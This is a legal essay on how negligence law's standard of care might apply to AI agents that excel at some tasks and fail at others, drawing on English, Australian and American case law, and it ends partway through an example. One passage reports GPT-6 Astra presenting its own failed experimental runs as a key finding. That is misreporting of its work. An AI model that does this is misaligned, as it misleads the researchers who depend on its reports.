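# The Standard of Care for AI Agents That Are Superhuman at Some Tasks and Subhuman at Others

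## Negligence, the reasonable person and uneven ability

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take the care they legally owe someone else. The level of care required is called the standard of care. Courts usually set it by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person, someone careful in the same circumstances, would have done. They expect more of specialists and people with superior skill, and make almost no allowance for learners. Judges developed these rules for human beings. AI agents, automated systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, now do work that people used to do. They are better than people at some of it and worse at the rest, and they sometimes cause harm. It is not obvious that courts can use the same rules to decide what to accept from them.

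To succeed in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the breach caused that harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has been careless but owes no damages. Duty is usually easy to establish when the harm is an injury or physical damage, because people owe one another reasonable care by default (Rane, 2024, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*). Courts are slower to find a duty when the loss is purely financial, which matters for agents that work only on computers. Most of the difficulty with AI is in deciding whether there was a breach, meaning conduct that falls below the standard of care.

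### An outside standard

The classic authority on breach is *Vaughan v Menlove*, which the English Court of Common Pleas decided in 1837. Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, near Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay heats up as it ferments and can catch fire without a spark. According to Rane, Menlove heard repeated warnings that the stack was a fire hazard, replied that he would chance it, and then built a chimney inside it. The stack caught fire anyway, and the flames reached the cottages.

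After the jury found against Menlove, his lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not be held responsible for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard tied to each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and he held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

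The rule protects people who cannot know how clever their neighbour is. Vaughan could see the haystack but could not tell how capable Menlove was, and his cottages would have burned whether stupidity or indifference caused the fire. The rule is somewhat unfair to defendants who did their best, since Menlove may have been incapable of doing better. Rane applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that erratic habits should not excuse a model or the people who run it, just as they do not excuse a person.

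Ordinary prudence also differs from ordinary behaviour. In Rane's example, the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but the reasonable driver never does. An AI as careful as the average person could therefore still fall short of the standard.

Because the standard is so open-ended, judges have looked for ways to make it more exact. The best known comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. The law requires the precaution when

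B < P × L.

Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in a block of flats, and a second temperature sensor would cost £300 a year. Without the sensor there is a 2% chance each winter that the agent misjudges the cold, the pipes burst and the tenants suffer £40,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × £40,000 = £800, which is more than £300, so leaving the sensor out is a breach. At a probability of 0.5% the expected loss falls to £200 and leaving it out is acceptable. (This assumes that the sensor removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, the right comparison in the first case would be £300 against £400.)

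Courts rarely have figures this precise. The formula also depends on a probability that the defendant could have known about. An owner who had no reason to suspect that the agent would ever misread the cold is not careless for leaving out the sensor, however likely the error actually was. With AI agents, P is often the hardest of the three figures to obtain.

### The agent or the company

Nobody can sue the heating agent, which owns nothing and is not a person in law. Herbosch (2025) notes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that some reformers want to grant AI legal personhood. As the law stands, the tenants have to sue a company or an individual, and the court can then choose whose conduct to examine.

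A court can examine the agent's conduct and ask whether a careful human caretaker, given the same readings, would have turned the heating off. If not, the conduct fell below the standard of care and the company is liable for it, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness. Or the court can examine the company's own conduct and ask whether the people who built and deployed the agent took reasonable care over its training data, its testing, the limits on what it could do and its supervision once it was running.

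A court can reach a different result depending on whether it judges the agent's conduct or the developer's. Suppose the developer tested the agent on a hundred thousand winter readings without a failure, but one January night the agent misreads minus 8 degrees as plus 8 and shuts down the tenants' boiler. A caretaker who did that would be careless, yet the developer may have done everything anyone could fairly ask. In that case, the tenants win if the court judges the agent and lose if it judges the developer.

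According to Herbosch, American negligence law currently looks at the conduct of the company, so the victim must prove that whoever built or used the agent was careless. Herbosch thinks the law may need to give more weight to the agent's own behaviour as AI grows more capable. For now, he would place most of the responsibility on developers, who control the training and safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices. Users would be responsible to the extent that they could understand the risk. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate has little excuse, but the buyer of an automated car can hardly be expected to understand how it might fail.

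*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) identified a deeper problem with judging people. Every theory of negligence confines liability to harm that more care could have avoided. But developers build many AI tools to find patterns that humans cannot see, and humans will often be unable to foresee such a tool's errors. Those errors occur at a known rate, but nobody is at fault for them. AI might then reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims without a claim. Selbst wrote mostly about systems that advise a human decision-maker, and assumed that AI was primarily a tool. The gap in liability is wider for an agent that acts on its own, because there may be no doctor or driver involved whose care a court could examine.

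The tenants may also be unable to prove causation. They would have to show that better testing would have caught the fault, and the developer holds nearly all the information about it. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes compensate a patient for losing a chance of recovery. The award is the whole loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's failure caused it. If proper testing had a 40% chance of catching the heating fault, tenants who lost £40,000 would recover £16,000.

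### Product liability

Product liability law can avoid these questions about conduct because the court examines the product itself. It makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

Selbst describes the three kinds of product defect that American courts recognise. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, as an exploding soda bottle does, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is in the blueprint itself. Courts look for one either by asking how safe consumers expect the product to be or by applying a risk-utility test, which compares the design's costs and benefits with those of a safer, reasonable alternative. The third kind is a failure to warn.

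Strict liability for manufacturing defects mostly doesn't cover harmful AI outputs, although it can apply even when the developer wasn't careless. Herbosch points out that these outputs usually come from training and seldom from a faulty part, so courts tend to treat them as design defects. The risk-utility test then weighs precaution against risk much as the Hand formula does. He would treat poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. Selbst worries that if every AI case became a product liability case, professionals could escape their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer.

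The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The claimant need not prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

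The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property and data. A firm that loses money through an agent's bad advice must still rely on contract or negligence. A separate EU proposal would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but it never became law. Even where the directive applies, a judge has to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect of an agent, which is hard when the agent's ability varies from one task to the next.

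### Jagged capability

An agent has jagged capability when it does better than people at some tasks and worse at others, often in ways that are hard to predict. The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports two experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2023. The consultants first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it well.

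In one experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks of a kind GPT-4 was good at, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Human graders scored the answers of consultants who had access to GPT-4 about 40% higher than those of the control group, and the consultants with access also worked faster and finished more of the tasks. Those who had scored in the lower half on a practice task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the upper half.

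The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but details in their interview notes pointed to a different answer. Of those working alone, 84.5% got it right, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received the introduction. Graders still rated the AI users' recommendations more highly, even the wrong ones, so a client would have had trouble telling where the AI had failed.

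The evidence is limited because the experiments measured people working with an AI, not an AI working alone. The researchers also designed the brand task for GPT-4 to get wrong, so the result proves that such tasks exist but is little evidence of how common they are. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), and by then much stronger models had replaced GPT-4.

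Models newer than GPT-4 are still uneven. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a test of six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a top rank on the index was a poor guide to whether Epoch could give a model an employee's work.

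An earlier round in October, with older models, gives a better idea of where the models fail. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the models were given 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. They had about the same context a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis and badly on work that called for judgment.

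*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, while running a pilot experiment on other AI models, allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A junior researcher might make the first mistake, but the second is odder in a system that had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

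Epoch is one organisation with its own house style, and some of its graders' criticisms may be a matter of taste. Ethan Mollick, a business professor and one of the researchers behind the consultant study, met the same ambiguity in his own trials. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, which he thought would have taken people months, and his checks found no major errors. Yet the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game, and the readings of the poems were confident but ignored what Auden had said about them. The model could fix each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it identified none of them unprompted. He concludes that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably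 also harder to test for.

Human ability is uneven too, but less so. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later research has found the same pattern across many mental tests. In the consultant study, a person's score on the practice task predicted their score on the main one, though the researchers had designed the two to be alike. Everyday institutions depend on this regularity. For example, a driving examiner watches a candidate for well under an hour and infers how they will cope with roads and weather not included in the test.

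An AI's abilities are related to some extent. Better models tend to be better at many things, which is why a single index of benchmark scores can be useful. But the relation is looser than it is in people, and it does not follow human intuitions about which tasks are alike. If a heating agent has taken ten thousand correct temperature readings, that is good evidence about its next ordinary reading. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent will do when a sensor fails or a tenant writes to say that the radiators are cold, although a human caretaker who could manage the readings could almost certainly handle both of those situations.

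Negligence law relies on inferring what a person should be able to do in a given task from facts about that person. A court expects more of a specialist, for example, or of someone with long experience. This inference is unreliable for an AI agent with jagged capability, and may lead a court to demand too much of it at one task and too little at the next.

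## The learner driver in Nettleship v Weston (1971)

The law could hold an AI agent to a lower standard of care on tasks it does badly. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal considered lowering the standard for learner drivers and decided against it.

Mr Nettleship agreed to teach his friend Mrs Weston to drive after checking that the insurance covered him as a passenger. During one lesson she turned a corner and he told her to straighten the wheel. According to E-Law Resources' *Nettleship v Weston*, she panicked and didn't. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to turn the wheel himself, but the car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post. Nettleship fractured his kneecap and sued her.

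Mrs Weston argued that the court should lower the standard of care for learners, but the court held that she had to drive like a competent and experienced driver. She had not, so she was in breach, even though she may have been driving as well as any beginner could. But Nettleship had been sharing the controls, and she had to pay only half his damages, as the Divisional Court of Barbados noted in *Hinkson v Holder* (1990). Courts make this kind of reduction for contributory negligence, a claimant's failure to take reasonable care for their own safety. This lets them account for the teacher's role without changing what they expect of the pupil.

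### Where the three judges differed

All three judges agreed that a learner owes pedestrians and other motorists the care of a competent driver. They disagreed about passengers who know the driver is a beginner. The High Court of Australia later examined their reasons in detail in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008).

Lord Denning wanted one standard for everyone. In criminal law, trying hard is no defence for a learner who drives badly, and he saw no reason to hold her to a lower standard towards people on the road, ordinary passengers or the instructor. A learner's "incompetent best is not good enough", he wrote. He acknowledged that this had little to do with blame, and said the learner was not morally at fault. Parliament required every driver to carry insurance, but an injured person could reach the insurer's money only if the driver was legally liable, so judges made sure the driver was liable.

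Lord Justice Salmon thought that a special relationship between driver and passenger could lower the standard or remove the duty altogether. He followed the Australian judge Owen Dixon, who in 1948 had considered the claim of a man who accepted a lift from a drunk driver. Dixon thought the care a passenger could expect depended on the relationship he had chosen to enter, so someone who knowingly got into a car with a drunk driver could not complain about drunken driving.

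Lord Justice Megaw found Dixon's principle attractive in theory but unworkable. Under it, one mistake at the wheel could breach the driver's duty to a pedestrian but not to the instructor. Courts would have to work out exactly how inexperienced the driver was and how much the passenger knew about it. They also could not confine the principle to learners, because experienced drivers can have physical defects and bad tempers that their passengers know about. Megaw did not mention insurance, so his argument does not depend on it.

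Mrs Weston also argued that Nettleship had consented to the risk by getting into the car. In *Nettleship v Weston* Lord Denning answered that knowing about a risk and being willing to run it are not enough. The claimant must have agreed to give up any claim, and Nettleship had not, since he asked about the insurance before getting in. In the Barbados case, the instructor let a pupil take a driving test in his new van, although he had told the pupil that he wasn't ready. The pupil reversed the van into two poles. The magistrate decided that the instructor had accepted the risk, and the instructor lost his appeal.

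### The Australian detour

For 22 years, Australian courts applied a lower standard of care to inexperienced drivers when the injured person was the passenger supervising them. In *Cook v Cook* (1986), an unlicensed beginner hit a concrete pole and injured her supervising passenger. The High Court held that she owed her supervisor only the care expected of an unqualified and inexperienced driver. She still lost because, according to Case Judgments' *Cook v Cook (1986)*, she had accelerated off the road to avoid a parked car, which the majority thought careless even for a beginner.

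The High Court changed its mind in *Imbree v McNeilly*. Paul Imbree was travelling through the Northern Territory with two of his sons, an adult friend and Jesse McNeilly, a 16-year-old who had neither a licence nor a learner's permit. McNeilly had driven without trouble earlier in the trip, so Imbree let him drive on a wide gravel road. McNeilly steered right to avoid a piece of tyre. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but McNeilly turned sharply left and accelerated, and the car rolled. The accident left Imbree tetraplegic, and the trial judge assessed his damages at more than A$9.5 million.

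Four judges heard the case before it reached the High Court. All of them had to apply *Cook*, which meant separating errors due to inexperience from errors due to ordinary carelessness, and they reached four different results. The trial judge found carelessness in steering around the tyre. Of the three appeal judges, one found it in swerving off the road and another in both the swerve and the acceleration. The third thought McNeilly had done nothing worse than one could expect from such an inexperienced driver.

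Six of the seven High Court judges then rejected *Cook*. The seventh, Justice Heydon, preferred not to say whether it was right, as the Singapore commentary *Imbree v. McNeilly* (2009) notes. The main objection was that *Cook* applied two standards to one driver in one accident, depending on whether the victim was supervising. Other road users can see a learner's L-plates, and passengers in the back usually know the driver is inexperienced, yet nobody had suggested that the learner owed them a lower standard of care.

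Three of the judges added in a joint judgment that there is a limit to what a supervisor can do without dual controls. If he could have prevented the accident, the court can reduce his damages. Imbree lost 30% of his damages because he had not told McNeilly to drive over the tyre or to avoid sudden moves on a dirt road. If a supervisor could not have prevented the accident, it is hard to see why his role should matter.

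The judges disagreed about whether compulsory insurance should affect the standard of care. Justice Kirby would have found it difficult to abandon *Cook* without compulsory insurance, because he thought courts very unlikely to make someone in McNeilly's position pay millions personally. Chief Justice Gleeson thought this probably reversed cause and effect. Drivers must insure because cars can do great harm, and a rule that depended on insurance could set a different standard for an equally dangerous activity that didn't require it.

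The disagreement between Gleeson and Kirby matters for AI agents because few agents outside driving do work that legally requires insurance. The full standard would still apply to them on Gleeson's reasoning, while a court following Kirby might first ask who would really pay. Herbosch's point that developers can spread the cost through their prices would then favour the full standard.

### Junior doctors and the post they fill

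In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal considered what level of skill to expect when a hospital divides work among people with different levels of skill. Martin Wilsher was born prematurely. A junior doctor in the special care unit put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading readings of the oxygen in his blood. Staff gave him too much oxygen, and he developed retinopathy of prematurity, which damages the eyes. The junior doctor had asked a more senior colleague to check the catheter, but the colleague missed the mistake.

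The health authority argued that its staff had done their best given their inexperience. The court rejected this, as Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988* reports. The majority held that the standard depends on the post, so a junior houseman in a specialised unit must have the skill that the post requires, even on the first day. Lord Justice Glidewell added that an inexperienced doctor doing specialist work should ask a senior for help when it may be needed, and that a doctor who asks will often have met the standard despite making a mistake. The junior doctor had asked for help and was not negligent, but the authority was liable for the senior colleague's error. The claim later failed in the House of Lords on causation, as Levy explains in *Wilsher revisited*.

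Doctors don't always have to consult a more senior doctor. Counsel's *Chappell v Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* reports a decision that a clinician was entitled to proceed without doing so, on the information she had.

Some tasks are so basic that a doctor's rank makes no difference to the standard of care. *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a 13-month-old girl whose parents had called for help before dawn after seeing her eyes roll. At the hospital, a 25-year-old senior house officer, a junior grade of doctor, failed to find out what had prompted the visit. She diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent the girl home. The girl had meningitis, which left her deaf and with permanent brain damage.

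The trial judge thought a consultant would have asked one more question, but that this was too much to expect of a junior doctor. The appeal judges disagreed. Doctors learn to take a history early in medical school, so the junior should have asked any question a consultant should have asked. The judges did not lower the standard for her inexperience or raise it for her six months in a paediatric department.

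The trial judge had also excused her for missing subtle signs of illness when she examined the girl, because spotting them required more experience. The appeal judges did not need to reopen that finding. A court can therefore expect a consultant's skill from a junior doctor at one task and less at another, within the same 25-minute consultation.

That is close to the task-by-task approach that jagged capability seems to call for. But the standard varies with the demands of the post, not with the individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Lord Justice Jackson also noted that the approach works in hospitals because they have a clear hierarchy. An AI agent often has no recognised rank, and a court may first have to decide which human trade to compare it with.

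### Children, disability and sudden illness

Courts do make allowances for some people. They usually compare a child with other children of the same age. Under Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, the comparison also accounts for the child's intelligence and experience. The allowance does not apply when a child does something dangerous that adults normally do.

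The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961). A 12-year-old boy drove a motorboat behind a couple who were fishing, and the propeller caught Mrs Dellwo's line. According to Quimbee's *Dellwo v. Pearson*, the line ran out and pulled the rod down, the reel broke, and a piece flew through her glasses and injured her eye. The trial judge had told the jury to compare the boy with other children. The Supreme Court held that anyone operating a car, aeroplane or powerboat must meet the adult standard, because other people usually can't tell how old the operator is and could do little to protect themselves if they knew.

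Section 11 of the *Restatement* compares a physically disabled person's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. A blind man is not careless for failing to see an obstacle, though he may be careless if he crosses a busy road without a cane or other aid. In a passage Jackson quoted in *FB*, the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that the defect must be distinct and that everyone must be able to recognise that it makes certain precautions impossible. Section 11 makes no similar allowance for an adult's mental disability, which is consistent with how the court treated Menlove and his haystack.

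Sudden illness can be a complete excuse. In *Mansfield v Weetabix Ltd* (1997), a lorry driver, Terence Tarleton, missed a bend and crashed into a shop, after two minor incidents earlier that day. He had a tumour that lowered his blood sugar and starved his brain of glucose, and he did not know it. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent.

In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, as quoted by E-Law Resources, Lord Justice Leggatt compared Tarleton with a competent driver who is unaware of any condition that might impair his driving. He said that ignoring Tarleton's illness would impose strict liability. It made no difference that the illness had come on gradually. A driver who feels unwell and carries on cannot use this excuse, because it depends on not knowing about the illness.

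### Knowing one's limits

These decisions make little allowance for people who are bad at something dangerous, but people can still deal with a weakness before it hurts anyone. Gleeson observed in *Imbree* that taking on an activity without the skill to do it safely can itself be negligent. He also thought that a novice may sometimes need to be more cautious than an experienced driver. A beginner can slow down or choose a quieter road, and a junior doctor can ask for help.

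In an older Australian example, a customer takes his watch to a blacksmith for repair. The customer may have accepted a low standard of skill, but the joint judgment in *Imbree* suggested that a sensible blacksmith should perhaps refuse the job.

One objection, as in Menlove's case, is that courts blame people who did their best. Jackson accepted in *FB* that this is harsh and called the standard an imperfect compromise. *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) describes the rule as a bit unfair on learner drivers, but describes being injured by them as equally unfair on everyone else.

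Another objection is that learners need practice. As Kirby noted, every competent driver was once a learner who had to gain experience on public roads. Holding beginners to the full standard makes them liable for mistakes that are a predictable part of learning something useful. But an insurer or employer usually pays, so the rule rarely ruins anyone. If it did, the case for a lower standard would be much stronger.

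The company behind an AI agent has less reason to complain than Mrs Weston, because it decides when to release the agent and what work to give it.

### "The system is still learning"

Such a company might still defend a mistake by saying that its agent is new and improving. In driving, this defence should fail for the same reason as Mrs Weston's. Calling an automated car a beta version is like putting L-plates on it, which does not reduce the care owed to pedestrians. In other work, *Wilsher* points to a similar result. A company that puts an agent in charge of a building's heating has given it a caretaker's post, so the company should be liable if the agent fails to show the skill expected of a caretaker.

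The beta label could matter more to a customer who agreed to supervise the agent. Suppose a landlord signs up to test the heating agent and promises to check its decisions every evening. One night he forgets, the agent turns off the boiler, and the pipes burst in his own flat and in the tenants' flats. A court could reduce the landlord's damages for contributory negligence, as courts did for Nettleship and Imbree. The tenants made no such promise, so they should recover in full. If the landlord had checked but had only seconds to react, he would be more like a passenger without dual controls, and a reduction would be hard to justify.

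In one respect, comparing the agent with a learner is too generous. Gleeson's reasoning assumed that McNeilly was inexperienced but capable of driving safely, and McNeilly's earlier driving supported this. An agent with jagged capability may be incapable of part of the job. In that case, the careless act is giving it the job, and a court should look at whoever did so. Many agents also don't learn on the job. The developer trains a model, releases it and later replaces it, so the agent would not improve with more time in the building.

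Asking for help is a more promising way for an agent to meet the standard. If a heating agent alerted a human whenever a reading looked wrong, a court might find no breach, by analogy with *Wilsher*, even if the pipes froze. However, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, and GPT-6 Astra did not when it presented its own failed runs as a finding in Epoch's pilot experiment. The developer may therefore need to impose the limit from outside. For example, a rule that a human must review any reading more than ten degrees from the local forecast would have caught an agent that read minus 8 as plus 8.

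### A weakness nobody knew about

*Mansfield* offers the company a better defence. If nobody knew that the agent would misread the temperature, the company might seem as blameless as Tarleton.

The comparison is weak if the court judges the agent's own conduct. Tarleton was a competent driver until an illness interfered. An agent that misreads a number because of how the developer trained it is working normally and doing the job badly, so it is more like Menlove. A memory chip that failed without warning and corrupted a correct reading would be closer to Tarleton's tumour.

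If the court judges the company, the question is whether the company should have known. A developer that tested a hundred thousand winter readings but none below zero would have a poor excuse, but it would have a much better one if it had tested thousands of readings below zero and seen no errors.

Unlike Tarleton, even the careful developer has some warning, because it knows that agents like this have gaps in their ability, though not where they are. It is a little like a driver whose doctor has warned him that he could black out at any time, and who should not be driving. But if such general knowledge were always enough, releasing any agent would be negligent, and the court would be imposing the strict liability that Leggatt wanted to avoid.

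A better approach is to ask whether the company took precautions that work even if nobody knows where the gap is. A frost thermostat could keep the boiler on whenever the pipes fall below 5 degrees, whatever the agent decides. Suppose it costs £100 a year, and the chance that the agent lets the pipes freeze, for any reason, is 1%. With £40,000 at stake, the expected loss is £400, so leaving out the thermostat is a breach under the Hand formula. The developer may be able to estimate that 1% from the agent's overall record, even if it could not have predicted the particular mistake.

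The excuse also ends once the company should know about the defect. Tarleton did not realise that he was ill even after two minor incidents, but a company that runs the same agent in a thousand buildings can compare its records, and after the first burst pipe it should know that the other 999 are at risk. A robotaxi company whose cars keep failing at the same task, such as recognising a closed freeway lane, could rely on *Mansfield* for the first failure at most.

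## The jeweller who pierced ears in Philips v William Whiteley (1938)

A court that makes no allowance for beginners still has to choose whom to compare the defendant with, which is harder when people from more than one trade could have done the job.

Philips went to Whiteleys, a London department store, to have her ears pierced, and the store arranged for a jeweller named Couzens to do it. According to Revision World's *Skilled Activities*, he passed the needle through a flame before leaving his shop and disinfected his fingers. Philips then went into hospital for a major operation and developed an abscess on her neck. She sued the store, claiming that Couzens had used an infected needle.

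Mr Justice Goddard did not expect a jeweller to use a needle as clean as a surgeon would have wanted. He said that a customer who wants a surgeon's skill must go to a surgeon. Couzens, the jeweller, had shown the care one would expect from a man of his position and training, "being what he held himself out to be". Philips would have lost anyway, because she could not show that the infection entered when Couzens pierced her ears (*Philips v William Whiteley Ltd*).

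In law, people hold themselves out as having a skill when they lead others to believe they have it. Such claims matter because customers can rarely test a skill before relying on it. Philips could not judge Couzens's hygiene, but she could find out that he was a jeweller and go elsewhere if that worried her. Couzens controlled what he claimed to be, and if he had advertised minor surgery, she could reasonably have expected a surgeon's precautions.

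### The professional standard

Courts apply similar reasoning to professionals, who must show the care and skill of a competent member of the profession whose work they take on. The leading English statement of this standard is Mr Justice McNair's direction to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957).

John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The doctor passed a current through his brain to cause a convulsion, but gave him no muscle relaxant and had his jaw and shoulders supported without otherwise restraining him. The convulsion drove the heads of both thigh bones through their sockets, fracturing his pelvis on each side. Relaxants would have almost eliminated the risk of a fracture, but competent doctors disagreed about whether to use them.

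McNair told the jury to compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled person who practises and claims to have the same skill, not with an ordinary passenger on a London bus, who has no medical skill. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. He need not be among the best, but he cannot stubbornly keep operating without antiseptics after informed opinion has turned against it. The jury found for the hospital.

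Where a profession has several accepted practices, the lowest of them is therefore the legal minimum, as the Court of Appeal said in 2000 in *Micheal Hyde and Associates Ltd v J D Williams and Co Ltd*. Outside the professions, judges give custom less weight. *The Professional Standard of Care* quotes a 1930 judgment: "Neglect of duty does not cease by repetition to be neglect of duty."

The House of Lords limited the *Bolam* test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had breathing trouble in hospital, and no doctor came when a nurse called. His breathing then failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The case depended on whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway, and the experts disagreed. In a passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson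 said that a professional opinion does not protect a defendant unless the judge is satisfied that it is reasonable or responsible. He expected judges to reject such opinions only rarely. According to Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, he found the defence experts' opinion logical, so the family lost. Since 2015 British courts have also refused to let medical opinion settle which risks a doctor must tell a patient about.

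In the United States, Section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) states a similar rule. Anyone who provides services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have in similar communities, unless they claim to have more or less. An AI agent belongs to no profession, so New Mexico's jury instruction for service contracts, NMOneSource's *Implied warranty to use reasonable skill* (1991), would be easier to apply. It covers any work that needs some learning, training or experience, and the standard is what a careful person skilled in that work would do.

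### A householder and a herbalist

Sometimes the defendant has claimed no skill, and the court must choose a comparison from the job alone. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), Cooper had fitted a new handle to his own back door. Wells, a visiting tradesman, fell when he pulled the door hard to shut it and the handle came off. An expert said Cooper should have used longer screws. The Court of Appeal asked how a reasonably competent carpenter would have done such a small domestic job, whatever Cooper's own skill. It did not hold him to what a professional might have promised a paying customer, and Wells lost.

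*Shakoor v Situ* (2000) was harder because the defendant belonged to a group with its own standards. Kang Situ had studied traditional and modern medicine in China for five years and had practised in Beijing, but he was not qualified as a doctor in Britain. Abdul Shakoor consulted him about harmless fatty lumps under his skin, which Western doctors could treat only by surgery. Situ gave him ten sachets of herbs. After nine doses Shakoor became very ill, and he died of liver failure caused by a rare, unpredictable reaction.

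His widow argued that letters and articles in journals such as *The Lancet* had linked similar remedies to liver damage. Situ had read none of them and relied on Chinese textbooks that described the treatment as safe.

The judge, Bernard Livesey, refused to judge Situ simply by the standard of other herbalists or by that of orthodox doctors. *The Standard of Care Applicable to Practitioners of Alternative Medicine* (Fordham, 2001) sets out Livesey's reasons. If herbalists alone set the standard, the followers of any therapy could dictate it to the court. As for orthodox doctors, Shakoor had chosen not to see one, so his widow could hardly complain that he had not received an orthodox doctor's treatment.

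Livesey therefore judged Situ as a herbalist working alongside orthodox medicine. Such a practitioner must make sure that a remedy is safe and cannot rely on tradition alone. He must also have a way to learn about bad reactions reported in orthodox journals, such as joining an association that monitors them. Situ still won, because Livesey thought that a careful general practitioner could have missed the articles, or read them and still considered the herbs safe enough to prescribe. Fordham approves of the compromise but thinks Situ was fortunate, since he knew nothing about the warnings and avoided liability only because they turned out to be weak.

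The ruling suggests that a court might not excuse a company just because its agent performed as well as other AI agents. If agents were compared only with one another, developers could set their own standard, which is what Livesey feared from alternative therapists. The company should also have to know the hazards familiar to people who do the same work. An agent that advises on medicines would fall short if it missed a dangerous interaction that every pharmacist knows about, even if rival agents missed it too.

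### When a generalist must refer

A general practitioner does not need a heart surgeon's skill, but Fordham notes that a doctor is negligent if they fail to refer a patient to someone with the necessary skill when circumstances call for it. The usual comparison with competent peers applies to that decision, so a general practitioner must notice what a competent general practitioner would notice and recognise that the patient needs a specialist, but does not have to identify the disease.

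Someone who goes ahead anyway cannot rely on a modest job title. In a Malaysian case that Fordham describes, a traditional eye healer operated twice on a patient, who lost the sight in his right eye. The operations were work for a qualified eye doctor and the healer should not have attempted them, so the court did not need to decide how skilled a traditional healer should be. Even people who claim no skill may need to find someone who has it. lawreports.nz (1958) summarises a New Zealand decision that a property owner without technical knowledge must get good technical advice on repairs and follow it.

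In *Wilsher*, Lord Justice Mustill tied a doctor's duty to "the act which he elects to perform", whatever the doctor's experience. An AI agent that answers every question it receives elects to perform many acts, and it may be bad at noticing which ones are beyond its ability. A court that compared it with a competent generalist would not accept that as an excuse.

### A letter, a contract and a mole

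Suppose a company sells a general AI assistant, and a photographer uses it for three jobs. She asks it to write a letter ending the lease on her studio, to read the 14-page lease for a new studio, and to look at a photograph of a mole on her shoulder. It makes a mistake in each job, and a court judges its conduct as it would judge a person's.

She told the assistant to end the lease on 30 June, but it wrote 30 July, and she had to pay another month's rent. The right comparison is a competent clerk, who would have copied the date correctly. Modest advertising would not help the company, because this mistake is careless even for someone with no special skill. Bolder advertising could raise the standard of care the company owes her. For example, if the company had offered "legal letters", the assistant should also have checked how much notice the lease required.

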